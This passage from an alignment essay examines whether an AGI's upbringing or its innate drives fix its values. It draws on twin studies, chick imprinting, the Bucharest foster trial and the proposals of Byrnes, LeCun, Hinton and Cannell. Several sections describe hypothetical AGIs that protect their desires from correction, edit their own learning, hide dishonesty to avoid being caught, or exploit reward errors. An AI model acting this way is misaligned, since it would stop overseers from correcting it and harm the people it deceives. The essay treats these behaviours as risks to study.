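E = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

No share of the variation can be negative, so the model must be wrong about neuroticism. Byrnes thinks the mistake is to assume that the genes' effects add up. If some effects require two particular gene variants together, siblings will be less alike than the model predicts, because they share about half of their variants but only about a quarter of the pairs. If D is the share due to pairs and the home has no effect, then A + D = 0.42 and ½A + ¼D = 0.14, which gives A = 0.14 and D = 0.28. Genes would then account for 42% of the variation, mostly through pairs.

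Byrnes gives the example of thrill-seeking and weak bones, which might multiply each other's effect on a person's chance of a serious sports injury, even if the genes for one act only in the brain and the genes for the other only in the ankles. If drives combine in the same way, designers can't test each of an AGI's drives separately and add up the results.

The second calculation rests on the assumption that the home has no effect, so it can't be evidence for it. Adoption studies test that assumption more directly. Adopted siblings share a home without sharing genes, and their adult personalities are usually hardly more alike than those of strangers. In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that identical twins raised apart were almost exactly as similar in personality as identical twins raised together.

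### Personality, politics and religion

In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined nearly all published twin studies. *Missing compared to what?* gives the totals as almost 18,000 traits, 2,748 publications and more than 14.5 million twin pairs. Across all traits, genes accounted for 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023) also puts the average genetic share for behavioural traits at about 50%. As early as 1976, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols noted how uniform the gap between identical and fraternal twins was across traits, in data that included the personalities and interests of 850 pairs.

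The averages are only approximate. For cognitive traits, Polderman's two methods put the shared environment at 10% and 18%. Polderman's group also concluded that the data left little room for effects that depend on combinations of genes, which seems to contradict Byrnes. But a shared home raises the fraternal twins' correlation above half the identical twins' correlation, and combinations of genes lower it below half, so the two effects can cancel out. An average over thousands of traits can therefore look simple even if many individual traits aren't.

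The average also mixes adults with children, and the home matters more while people still live in it. In the adoption study where a mother's praise seemed to offset a child's inherited risk of callousness, the children were 27 months old, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last until they were 30.

*Heritability: Five Battles* cites a 2012 paper by Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott, who found that the shared environment strongly affects which party people identify with but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. Byrnes thinks that people pick a team in childhood and often never change it, but that each team is broad enough for them to find a place that suits them. Lindon Eaves and colleagues found in 1990 that the shared environment also strongly affects religious affiliation.

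In both cases, Byrnes thinks, childhood sets a default that many people keep. He thinks an upbringing has a lasting effect on unusual hobbies, careers and places to live for a different reason, which is that most people never try them. An adult has had about 200,000 hours of experience, so she has certainly tried being dishonest or vain, and has either liked it and continued or disliked it and stopped. But she almost certainly hasn't tried living in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, unless she grew up there. Growing up in Churubusco makes it a familiar and easy option, which it is for almost nobody else, but doesn't make anyone want to live there.

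If that is right, an AGI's upbringing should fade fastest where the alternatives to what it was taught are obvious. Lying is among the most obvious alternatives. Designers who taught an AGI to be honest could expect it to discover soon how useful dishonesty can be. After that, only its innate drives and the consequences of lying would keep it honest.

### What heritability figures leave out

Heritability is the share of the *differences* between people in a particular population that is associated with differences in their genes. A heritability of about half therefore doesn't mean that genes are responsible for half of a person's character, or that an AGI's drives would be responsible for about half of its values. Nearly everybody has two arms because of genes, but the heritability of the number of arms is low, since most people who have lost one lost it in an accident. Gamma and Liebrenz,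 in *Rethinking heritability*, distinguish this technical meaning from the ordinary biological one. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that researchers are gradually measuring more accurately.

The figures therefore describe only the range of homes that researchers studied, most of which were middle-class homes in rich countries. An experience that every child has can be essential and still explain none of the differences between them. Twin studies also can't detect the effects of very rare kinds of parenting. Byrnes finds it plausible that a child raised by an exceptionally skilled therapist would be less prone to depression as an adult, but too few parents have such skills to affect the statistics. Nor can twin studies show the effects of anything new. Polderman's database stops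 at studies from 2012, according to *Majority of human traits do not show evidence for sex-specific genetic and environmental effects*, so it contains next to nothing about children who grew up with smartphones, and nothing about a brain-like AGI trained in a data centre.

A reader of *Heritability: Five Battles* described how ordinary homes could have much the same effect even if experience matters a great deal. When he was little, some older children made up a story about a man who kidnapped children in the neighbourhood. It frightened him so much that he asked his parents whether they could move, and as an adult he traced some of his anxiety to it. He assumes that calmer children soon forgot the story. In another middle-class neighbourhood he would never have heard it, but something else would probably have frightened him just as much. His anxiety would then be heritable, even though a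 particular experience had caused it. An AGI that encountered only what its designers chose might never find a substitute for an experience it missed.

Twin studies also can't confirm Byrnes's view that differences in personality come largely from differences in innate drives, since they don't reveal how the genes act. A reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gave the example of someone whose genes make him small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to him, so he has good reason to become more fearful, and he could learn that fear with the same reward function as everybody else. Turkheimer's book on the nature-nurture debate repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. If a society despised red-haired children, neglected them at home and bullied them at school, genes for red hair would correlate with low test scores. A twin study would count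 those scores as heritable, although changing how people treated the children would remove the difference.

Another problem with the simple twin model is that it counts interactions between genes and the shared environment as genetic, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*. If some children did well only with both a certain temperament and a certain kind of home, the model would count the whole effect as genetic. Byrnes doubts that such interactions are common, and cites a 2020 adoption study in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents on education added up. The callousness study did find an interaction, though in much younger children. In an agent that learns by the update rule, reward and experience multiply, so a designer should expect interactions.

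Identical twins raised together also differ more than they would if innate drives alone determined personality. Their neuroticism scores have a correlation of 0.42, so their shared genes and home leave more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that is measurement error and some is biological, since the average pair of identical twins differs by about 360 new mutations. The rest may be luck, such as a friend who introduces one twin to a good job and a spouse. Two copies of an AGI could start out identical, but they would still meet different people after release.

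The human evidence therefore supports Byrnes's argument only for upbringings that vary about as much as those in the studies, though this does not mean that parents can mould their children as they please. Byrnes still bases a research plan on this evidence in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He compares a person's genes to an AGI's source code and the adult's character to the trained machine, and he hopes to work out how differences in the strength of innate drives produce different kinds of adult. He also says that culture matters.

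### Learners that choose their own lessons

Genes may matter so much partly because people use their freedom to arrange their own experience. In 1983, the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney proposed that genes influence a child's surroundings in several ways. Parents who love reading may pass on both their genes and a house full of books. A cheerful baby gets more smiles than an irritable one. Children also look for company and activities that suit them, which becomes more important as they grow older and their parents decide less for them. This could explain why adopted siblings become less alike as they grow up, since each gradually leaves the shared environment for one of their own.

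Byrnes similarly thinks that adults gradually find the surroundings and habits that feel most natural to them. He also thinks that children choose whom to copy. They tend to admire slightly older children, who are doing things that would be useful to learn next, and many admire their parents less as they approach puberty. He quotes a Javanese shellfish diver who learned to dive even though her mother, instead of teaching her, shoved her away and screamed at her to find her own shellfish.

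Children start selecting their experiences long before they can choose their friends. In 2018, Linda Smith and colleagues used recordings from small cameras on babies' heads to argue that infants create their own curriculum. Very young babies see many faces, often close up. As they learn to sit, reach and crawl, they see fewer faces and more hands and objects. This sequence arises without planning from what a baby's body can do at each age, what the baby looks at and what adults hold in front of it, and each stage supplies material for the next.

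The designers of an AGI would face the same problem. Suppose they give two machines the same library of videos, but one machine's drives make faces rewarding to look at and the other's make puzzles rewarding to solve. The first will watch people and soon notice when they are upset. The second will watch chess lessons, and when it does see a person crying, it will understand less of what is happening and have less reason to keep watching. The machines will therefore learn very different things from the same library. Even if the designers played both machines the same videos in the same order, each would still choose what to attend to and what to think about afterwards.

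The drives therefore partly shape a designer's curriculum. If an experimenter raised a hundred machines in one environment to test how much drives matter, the environment would not stay the same for all of them.

Self-selection doesn't always help drives to overcome an upbringing, however, because a learner can also avoid whatever might change its mind. One reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* remarked that even if a person could in principle get from one way of living to any other, doing so might take more than a lifetime. As a teenager, Byrnes copied the fairly mainstream tastes of an older sibling he thought was very cool, and he didn't find an online community that suited him until he was past 30. In a survey of thousands of that community's readers, 72% of those with exactly one sibling were the older one. He suspects that many younger siblings with the right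 temperament never find the community because an older brother or sister got them interested in something else first. His explanation of the survey is only a guess, but it shows how a learner might miss what its drives would have rewarded most.

### Can a culture create a drive?

Byrnes assumes that drives stay fixed while experience changes. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role, arguing that people learn from it some of the mental mechanisms that others consider innate. She calls these "cognitive gadgets".

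A reader suggested a version of this view to Byrnes, using the example of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Infants seem to acquire it at around 8 to 12 months without anyone rewarding them for it. The reader suggested that they absorb it from adults who take it for granted. If children absorbed kindness the same way, it might not depend on any particular reward, and a good upbringing could achieve more than Byrnes thinks it can.

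Byrnes doubted the object permanence example because nobody has raised children in a culture that treats objects as impermanent. He also mentioned a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if hidden objects still existed. His main answer was that kindness and honesty can't be background assumptions, because even in an honest society people know they could lie. They decide whether to be honest each time they deal with somebody, so they need a motive, which he argued has to come from something they find rewarding.

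He explains imitation the same way. You might copy someone who takes an apple from a cabinet because you already wanted an apple. You might also take up skateboarding because the children you admire do it, in which case an innate social drive has given you a new desire.

The reader accepted that motives start in the Steering Subsystem, but suggested that early imitation might affect what people later find rewarding, so that some social drives would be partly cultural. This version is harder to dismiss. When people in the same culture differ in how much they want something, Byrnes tends to suspect an innate drive, and when whole cultures differ, he tends to suspect a learned norm. By this test the desire for status is innate, because he thinks it exists everywhere and is stronger in some people than in others. But if every culture taught a desire and some children took to it more than others,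 it would look innate by this test even though it was learned.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* suggests how the two views might fit together. It argues that approval has worked as a reward and disapproval as a punishment since early in human history, and that this helps pass on norms. Evolution could then have made approval rewarding, while culture shaped what people approve of. Byrnes's circuit works much like this, since the friend setting and the other person's apparent pleasure both depend on learning.

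What an AGI's drives reward would partly depend on the people around it, which weakens the claim that it would settle into whatever those drives reward. But this doesn't give its childhood a lasting influence if the AGI keeps learning whom to admire and what pleases them. An AGI that wanted approval might find honesty rewarding among people who value it and flattery rewarding among people who prefer it, whichever its designers had praised.

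## When early experience has lasting effects

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (2026), Byrnes starts from the idea that childhood's influence fades, then gives several reasons to doubt it. People who grow up in very different cultures or religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. With unlimited time, they might all drift towards whichever culture suited them best, but nobody has that long. An AGI may have even less time, because Byrnes expects it to do irreversible things quickly. It could also make permanent changes to itself, and its childhood could be far stranger than any human one.

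### Acting before the correction arrives

The toy agent that grew up among happy, smiling people left childhood with weights of 0.5 for welfare and 0.5 for smiles. Suppose it can either help one person who won't smile, which scores 0.5, or threaten two people into smiling, which at first scores 1. Each forced smile it sees lowers the smile weight by 10%. After six, the threat still scores about 0.53, and the agent prefers to help only after the seventh. If the choice comes up once and nobody can undo the result, the outcome depends on whether the agent has already seen at least seven forced smiles.

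A bigger plan makes the childhood error matter for longer. If the agent could force a thousand people to smile, it would need to see 66 forced smiles before it preferred to help the one person. By then the smile weight would be below 0.0005, which designers could easily mistake for zero.

Speed doesn't solve this problem. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run about a thousand times faster than a brain, though he says the figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed it could get twenty years of experience in a week, but it would also face big decisions sooner, and people would have only that week to notice a problem.

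### Desires that protect themselves

An AGI might also try to prevent the correction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is in the middle of a years-long disarmament project. Someone offers him a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because the project would suffer if he stopped caring about it. Byrnes uses this example to explain why AGIs would, by default, want to keep their present desires, since keeping them helps with almost any long-term goal, good or bad.

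The simplest way for an AGI to preserve its desires is to avoid whatever would change them, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. Designers would want it only in an AGI with good desires. An AGI could also lower its own learning rate, build a successor that learns differently, or inspect each change to its desires and cancel those it disliked. People have no real equivalent to these other methods, since brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

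The AGI would protect the desires it had when it first became able to protect them, which could be soon after its childhood or even during it. But Byrnes thinks this argument can be pushed too far. Some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many older people are happy with how their desires have changed. A cynic might answer that they had no choice. Still, an ambitious and self-aware agent can evidently have desires that lead it to accept some changes to itself.

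A learner can also get stuck with an early reaction that it would rather lose. In Byrnes's account, the brain can treat its own fear of spiders as evidence that the fear was correct. A person could meet thousands of harmless garden spiders without becoming any calmer, and might need carefully planned exposure therapy. The blogger Scott Alexander called this problem "trapped priors" in 2021.

### What a chick learns to follow

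In all these cases, the agent could still learn from new experience if it had enough time or met the right situations. Some animals, however, learn certain things easily only during a short *sensitive period* early in life. The best-known example is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick or duckling learns to recognise a companion, normally its mother, and stays close to it.

Chicks can imprint on inanimate objects. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that fifteen minutes with a rotating, brightly lit red box can make a chick prefer the box for at least two days. A chick that spends the same time with a blue cylinder will prefer the cylinder. The tendency to follow something is innate, but in this experiment experience alone determines whether the chick follows the box or the cylinder.

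Outside the laboratory, innate preferences narrow the range of things a chick is likely to imprint on. Chicks with no previous experience of a hen tend to approach a stuffed jungle fowl, mainly because of its head and face, though they will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat. Vallortigara and colleagues (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, showed moving points of light to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The chicks preferred points that moved like a walking animal, and a cat's movements attracted them as much as a hen's. In a farmyard, these crude preferences would usually lead a chick to a hen, and the chick would then learn through imprinting what that hen looks like.

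Brain damage can partly separate innate preferences from learned ones. In chicks, a small region of the forebrain stores what the animal has learned about the object it imprinted on. McCabe's 2019 review, *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that damage to this region was very effective at eliminating a learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder. It was only partly effective when the chick had trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, apparently because some of the attraction to the fowl did not depend on learning.

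Researchers have proposed a similar pair of processes in people. Newborn babies attend to face-like patterns, and later learn to recognise particular faces. Byrnes thinks social instincts work in the same way, with crude detectors for people training more flexible predictors. The chick experiments make that arrangement more believable, but they don't test whether it can produce compassion.

Imprinting is also less permanent than people often assume. In one experiment, researchers trained chicks with a box or a cylinder for either 15 or 60 minutes, then showed half of them the other object the next day. The chicks that saw the second object had a weaker preference for the first, though longer training somewhat reduced this effect. Chicks that live with other chicks after imprinting on an artificial object also become less attached to it.

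The timing of the sensitive period can change. If a chick finds nothing suitable to follow, the period can last a few days longer than usual. An injection of thyroid hormone can reopen it in chicks four to six days old, according to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*, although McCabe reports that the hormone can't extend it beyond about ten days. *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* reports that chicks that have imprinted once can imprint on new objects for much longer than researchers had assumed. Imprinting also seems to strengthen their preference for the way living things move. A chick that first imprints on a box could therefore still imprint on a hen later, with innate preferences correcting the early mistake.

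### Giving machines a chick's childhood

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has tried to find out what a machine would learn from an animal's early experience. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the experience of chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber. For the first week, the chicks saw only one object, a shape rocking back and forth on a screen. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and raised 312 artificial agents in it.

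The agents were rewarded only for curiosity, not for approaching the shape. Three programs measured curiosity in different ways, but all three gave more reward for novel views. To imitate the end of the sensitive period, the researchers turned off the agents' learning after training. They then tested chicks and agents on two choices, one between the familiar shape and a blank screen, and the other between the familiar shape, often shown from a new angle, and a different shape.

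| | Chicks | Artificial agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of time near the familiar shape instead of a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the shape from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The agents all had the same design but different random initial connection strengths, and they grew up in the same bare room. They ended up behaving in many different ways, while the chicks behaved much alike. Pak and colleagues speculate that animals' developmental programs keep the results of learning within narrow limits. If so, a designer who copied a good childhood without copying those limits could get machines that behave very differently from one another. But the chicks and agents differed in brain and body as well as in drives, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

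An earlier experiment from the same group shows more clearly how a sensitive period can preserve a behaviour that the reward did not specify. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, raised ten curious agents together in a virtual field and another ten without companions. They then stopped all learning, put agents together, and compared the distance between neighbours with the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. The distance was 0.40 times the random distance for agents that had grown up together and 1.19 times for those that had grown up alone, which largely ignored one another.

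A reward for unpredictable things led agents to seek familiar company because the other agents were the least predictable things in the field, so approaching them brought the most reward during training. The habit remained when learning stopped. Lee and colleagues point out that agents that kept learning would keep looking for unpredictable experiences and would not imprint.

The group later repeated this approach with artificial fish in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024). They raised four orange fish in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another, then stopped their learning. Most of the fish preferred fish of the colour they had grown up with. In a similar test, real zebrafish spent about 62% of their time with fish of the familiar type, while most of the artificial fish spent nearly all their time with them. Artificial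 fish that had grown up alone showed little or no preference. The orange and blue groups had the same curiosity drive, so their different upbringings explain why they preferred different colours.

McGraw and colleagues conclude that special mechanisms for learning social behaviour didn't need to evolve, because curiosity and reinforcement learning are enough. That may be true of swimming in groups, but newly hatched chicks already prefer faces and living movement, so at least one species evolved something more. Wanting company is also different from caring about one's companions, and none of the artificial fish had a chance to help another.

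### The children of the Bucharest institutions

No experiment could raise children in bare chambers, but conditions in Romania's institutions for abandoned children were disturbingly close to that. According to *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*, such institutions typically have many children per caregiver, a rigid daily schedule, and long periods when young children are left alone.

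The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in April 2001, is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes its design. The researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions, excluding those with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormal head size. They drew names from a hat to decide which children would stay in the institutions and which would move to foster families the researchers had found and trained. They also followed 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families.

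The random draw is valuable because foster parents might otherwise have picked the healthiest or most cheerful children. At 12, the children who had gone to foster care had more normal electrical brain activity than those who had stayed. At 16, they were also less irritable, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

Foster care also seemed to help more if it started early. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* lists the age before which moving a child had the greatest effect:

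| Outcome | Greatest effect if the child moved before |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive movements | 12 months |
| Speaking and understanding language | 15 months |
| Social skills at age 8, as rated by teachers | 20 months |
| General competence at age 12 | 20 months |
| Secure attachment to a caregiver | 24 months |
| IQ at 54 months | 24 months |
| Hormonal response to stress at age 12 | 24 months |

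These ages are less certain than the overall benefit of foster care. The draw decided which children moved, but not how old they were when they moved. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* warns that the timing and length of deprivation are hard to separate in studies like this. A child who moved at 26 months might have done worse because a sensitive period had ended or because of the extra year of neglect.

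The two groups also became more alike over time. The researchers had promised not to interfere with the other children's care, and many of those children later left the institutions too. By about age 12, children from the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. This convergence probably makes foster care look less beneficial than it was. On the other hand, only 89 of the original 136 children took part in a language assessment at about 18, and *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* rates all six reports it examined from the project as raising some concerns about bias.

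These results needn't contradict the adoption studies, which compared ordinary homes. *Sensitive Periods, Vasotocin-Family Peptides, and the Evolution and Development of Social Behavior* uses the term *experience-expectant learning* for normal development that depends on certain basic experiences, and gives vision as an example. Animals that see nothing early in life can develop a disorganised visual cortex, but they don't need to see any particular scene. Similarly, a toddler may need someone who talks to her and comes when she cries, but it matters much less which ordinary family that person belongs to.

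The project mostly measured abilities, attachment and reactions to stress, so it provides little evidence on whether deprivation changes a person's moral values. It does show that missing experience can have effects that last for years. Whether an AGI would be affected similarly depends on its design, because artificial neural networks have no sensitive periods unless programmers add them. An AGI without sensitive periods might catch up completely once it met people, provided it had done nothing drastic before then.

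### Under-sculpting and over-sculpting

Programmers could add a sensitive period on purpose, to preserve the good effects of a careful upbringing. Byrnes discusses this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where he compares reward's effect on an agent's desires to sculpting. An over-sculpted AGI has learned to fit its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's errors, for example by kidnapping people's families to extort good ratings. In an under-sculpted AGI, the updates stopped or never happened, so its desires still reflect whatever it learned earlier, as happened with the curious agents that sought familiar company.

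An AGI must keep learning facts to do anything important, and it could still do so if its desires stopped updating. It may need new desires much less, because it can plan using the ones it has. Byrnes admits, though, that stopping the updates might make it somewhat less capable.

The obvious method is to stop after a fixed time. Machine-learning engineers already use *early stopping* to keep a model from learning the random noise in its data, which works when the model learns the real pattern first. But an AGI might learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest, because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it. If he is right, there would be no good moment to stop.

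A more selective method is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AGI's world model and edit the value function to make that concept extremely desirable. Programmers would then let other desires change but never become as strong. Byrnes outlined this plan in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it.

Stopping the updates creates two new problems. The first is *path-dependence*, where an AGI's final desires depend on the order in which it acquired them. Designers can study a reward function and think about what would maximise it. But if an AGI freezes its own desires partway through training, they also have to know what it had learned by then, which could depend on its environment and even on the random numbers it started with. Byrnes considers this the minor problem, since designers could still make some guesses. Those guesses might be poor, given the variety among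 the 312 agents in the virtual chick chamber.

He is more worried about *concept extrapolation*, how an AGI would apply its old concepts to new situations. Suppose an AGI wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Persuading him to give up his faith would fit some of what the AGI associates with helpfulness and conflict with the rest. A person would think about the case from several angles, notice how each one felt, and eventually reach an opinion. An AGI without human-like social drives couldn't use them to do the same. It might pick an answer almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace "helpfulness" with more precise concepts, which would start with no value, so it would stop caring.

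Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they check whether it seems good to them, and so they use their own drives without noticing. The concept therefore appears to extend easily to new cases, although much of the judgment comes from those drives.

A reader disagreed, arguing that language models can already reason about unfamiliar moral cases and that people learn much of their morality from culture and argument. The reader pointed out that for most of history, people lived beside slaves and had no objection to slavery. Their innate drives were presumably much like ours, so this is good evidence that experience can change values a great deal. It is weaker evidence that childhood experience has lasting effects, because those people also lived in slave-owning societies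 as adults.

### Two dilemmas about updating

By July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes had reduced the problem to what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction is an immediate feeling that something is good, bad or dishonest. An AGI might learn such reactions from a program that labels statements as honest or dishonest, accurately at first. If the AGI keeps learning from the labels, new technology will eventually produce cases that the program labels wrongly, and the AGI will learn the program's mistakes. If the AGI stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they once did.

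Byrnes uses the term "value drift dilemma" for the related choice between locking in an AGI's values and letting them change. He describes going back and forth on both, rejecting one plan because it allowed too much change and then rejecting its replacement because it allowed too little.

He leans towards continued updating in both cases, but hopes to delay some of the difficulty by having the AGI advise people about new technologies before anyone uses them. Even so, he thinks hard philosophical reasoning could disrupt its concepts. He also hopes the AGI would use its foresight to preserve the values it cared about. Its upbringing would then still matter, because those values would be the ones it had already learned.

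Byrnes has also corrected one of his own explanations. In 2025 he imagined a supernatural being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, whom nobody on Earth will ever meet. He would refuse, and suggested this was partly because human compassion doesn't update when the beings it is directed at are absent. He now thinks the important point is that his reward function responds to his *belief* about whether the aliens are happy. He says a lack of updates, on its own, leads to things like phobias and risk aversion and doesn't make anyone nice.

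### When upbringing matters more than drives

Early experience matters most when innate drives are compatible with several outcomes and the first outcome then becomes hard to change. A red box and a blue cylinder satisfy a chick's urge to follow about equally well, so a few minutes' exposure to one of them can determine which it follows. A hen satisfies the urge better, and a chick that meets one early enough may leave the box to follow her. For an AGI, an irreversible act or an edit to its own code could prevent later experience from making this kind of correction.

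An upbringing can also outweigh innate drives if it lacks something the learner needs at a particular age, as seems to have happened in the Bucharest institutions. Two AGIs with very different social drives might turn out equally indifferent to people if neither met anyone until its desires had stopped changing.

But a learner's innate design also affects how much its early experience matters later. Thyroid hormone helps determine when a chick can imprint, and an AGI's programmers would decide when, if ever, its desires stop updating. They would have to choose before knowing how well its upbringing had gone, unless they could still change the setting later.

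## How other proposals divide the work

Anyone who designs a brain-like AGI has to decide which parts of it learning can change. Byrnes would write human-like social drives into the machine and, with misgivings, let its desires keep developing. Three researchers chose differently in plans they published in 2022. Yann LeCun relied mostly on drives that never change. Jacob Cannell wanted a few simple drives and a long upbringing in simulated worlds. Alex Turner used an even simpler reward and relied on the order of the machine's experiences.

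### LeCun's unchangeable drives

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* outlines the design LeCun proposed while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. His machine would plan as an actor-critic agent does, by imagining the result of an action and scoring it. It uses costs instead of rewards, so lower scores are better. The *intrinsic cost* measures the machine's discomfort, now or in a situation its world model predicts. The *critic* learns to predict the intrinsic cost further ahead. Apart from the reversed sign, the intrinsic cost and the critic are Byrnes's reward function and value function.

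Programmers would write the intrinsic cost by hand, and learning could never alter it. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it would rise when something damaged the machine or when the machine broke a hard-coded rule of behaviour. LeCun's paper suggests many other terms. The cost might rise when the battery runs low or the machine picks up a dangerous tool. It might fall when a legged robot stands up, when the machine meets something new, when a person praises it, or when it sees joy in people nearby. LeCun hoped this last term would produce empathy.

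Experience would supply the world model, the critic and the machine's habits. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) describes a machine that finds a good sequence of actions by slow planning, then trains a faster module to produce those actions directly.

LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the machine wouldn't drift towards bad behaviour, but a machine's values can change even when its drives are fixed. The toy agent's weights changed while its reward function stayed the same. LeCun's critic would also keep learning which situations lead to comfort, and the machine would choose its plans accordingly.

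### The missing code for kindness

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) shares many of LeCun's assumptions but objects that LeCun describes the drives toward kindness in a few phrases and never explains how to program them. The selfish drives would be easier to program, and they would give the machine reasons to resist people. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it.

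Leaving out hunger and pain wouldn't solve this problem. The machine probably needs curiosity to learn at all, and a curious machine has a reason to make sure that nobody can keep it from interesting things. Even a machine that wants to design better solar cells could do so more easily if it gained more power. Byrnes also doesn't think that treating the machine well or raising it in a loving family would be enough.

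LeCun's paper is too brief to show what a kind drive would look like in practice, so Byrnes fills in some details. In his version, programmers film a robot's surroundings and pay people to score the frames on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The programmers then train a neural network to predict the scores, add up the first four, subtract the score for pain, and use the total to lower the intrinsic cost. They also freeze the network, since LeCun wants this part of the machine to be unchangeable.

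A robot that gave people heroin until they thanked it would score 10 on each of the first four questions and 0 on the one about pain. If the questions count equally, its total would be 40, at least as high as that of any ordinary dinner party.

The network could also misjudge what it sees, and a frozen network can't learn from its mistakes. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and discovers that a strange texture makes a film wonderful to watch because the texture fools the network. Separately, the critic can misjudge unfamiliar plans, and a machine that searches many plans for the best score will tend to find the misjudged ones.

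Byrnes collected everything specific that LeCun's paper says about the intrinsic cost, and none of it explains how designers would check whether a drive had worked. They could watch how the machine treated people, but a machine with only selfish drives might also treat people well while it depended on them. Byrnes urged LeCun to work on the problem, which he doesn't think is hopeless, since most human brains contain some solution to it.

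### Obedient machines and motherly ones

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, brought a related idea to a much larger audience. He told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AIs would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Fortune (2025) reports that he wanted developers to stop trying to dominate such systems and instead give them something like a mother's instincts. He said a baby's control over its mother is the only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

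LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", as TechSpot (2025) reported. He would build machines that can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails. The Decoder (2025) lists some of his simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He described all these guardrails as the machine's equivalent of instincts.

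The two proposals differ more than LeCun's reply suggests. A mother looks after a baby without obeying it. If someone asked for help with a plan that would hurt them, a submissive machine would help, but a motherly one would refuse. A machine built to be both would need some way to rank the two guardrails. Hinton rejects submission because, according to the Greek news site Madata (2025), he expects systems much smarter than people to find ways around any rules meant to keep them obedient.

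Rules about robot arms are also much easier to write than empathy, because engineers can measure an arm's speed and its distance from a person. Byrnes's criticism of the 2022 paper therefore applies to these remarks too. Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that it wasn't clear how to build maternal instincts. He was still making the proposal in 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that it was "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, 2026). In October that year he argued that an AI's concern for people should last even if it became able to change its own programming. Researchers still have no reliable way to produce such a concern (IBTimes UK, 2026).

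Hinton thinks the maternal instinct might last because most motherly AIs wouldn't want us to die, and so wouldn't want to remove it. Byrnes's disarmament campaigner reasoned the same way when he turned down the meditation workshop. But by the same reasoning, an AI with a slightly wrong instinct would also have a reason to keep it.

A maternal instinct, like a chick's urge to follow, has to attach to the right creatures. A machine with this instinct would have to learn that people are its babies, and its designers would have to make sure it didn't adopt dolls or other machines instead.

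### Cannell's simulated childhoods

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a learning machine's character depends on its objective, its initial design and, above all, its training environment. He expects any successful AGI to end up with much the same objective and design as the brain, because the brain is already close to the most efficient solution. That leaves the environment as the part designers can control most, and he proposes raising agents in simulated worlds he calls *simboxes*.

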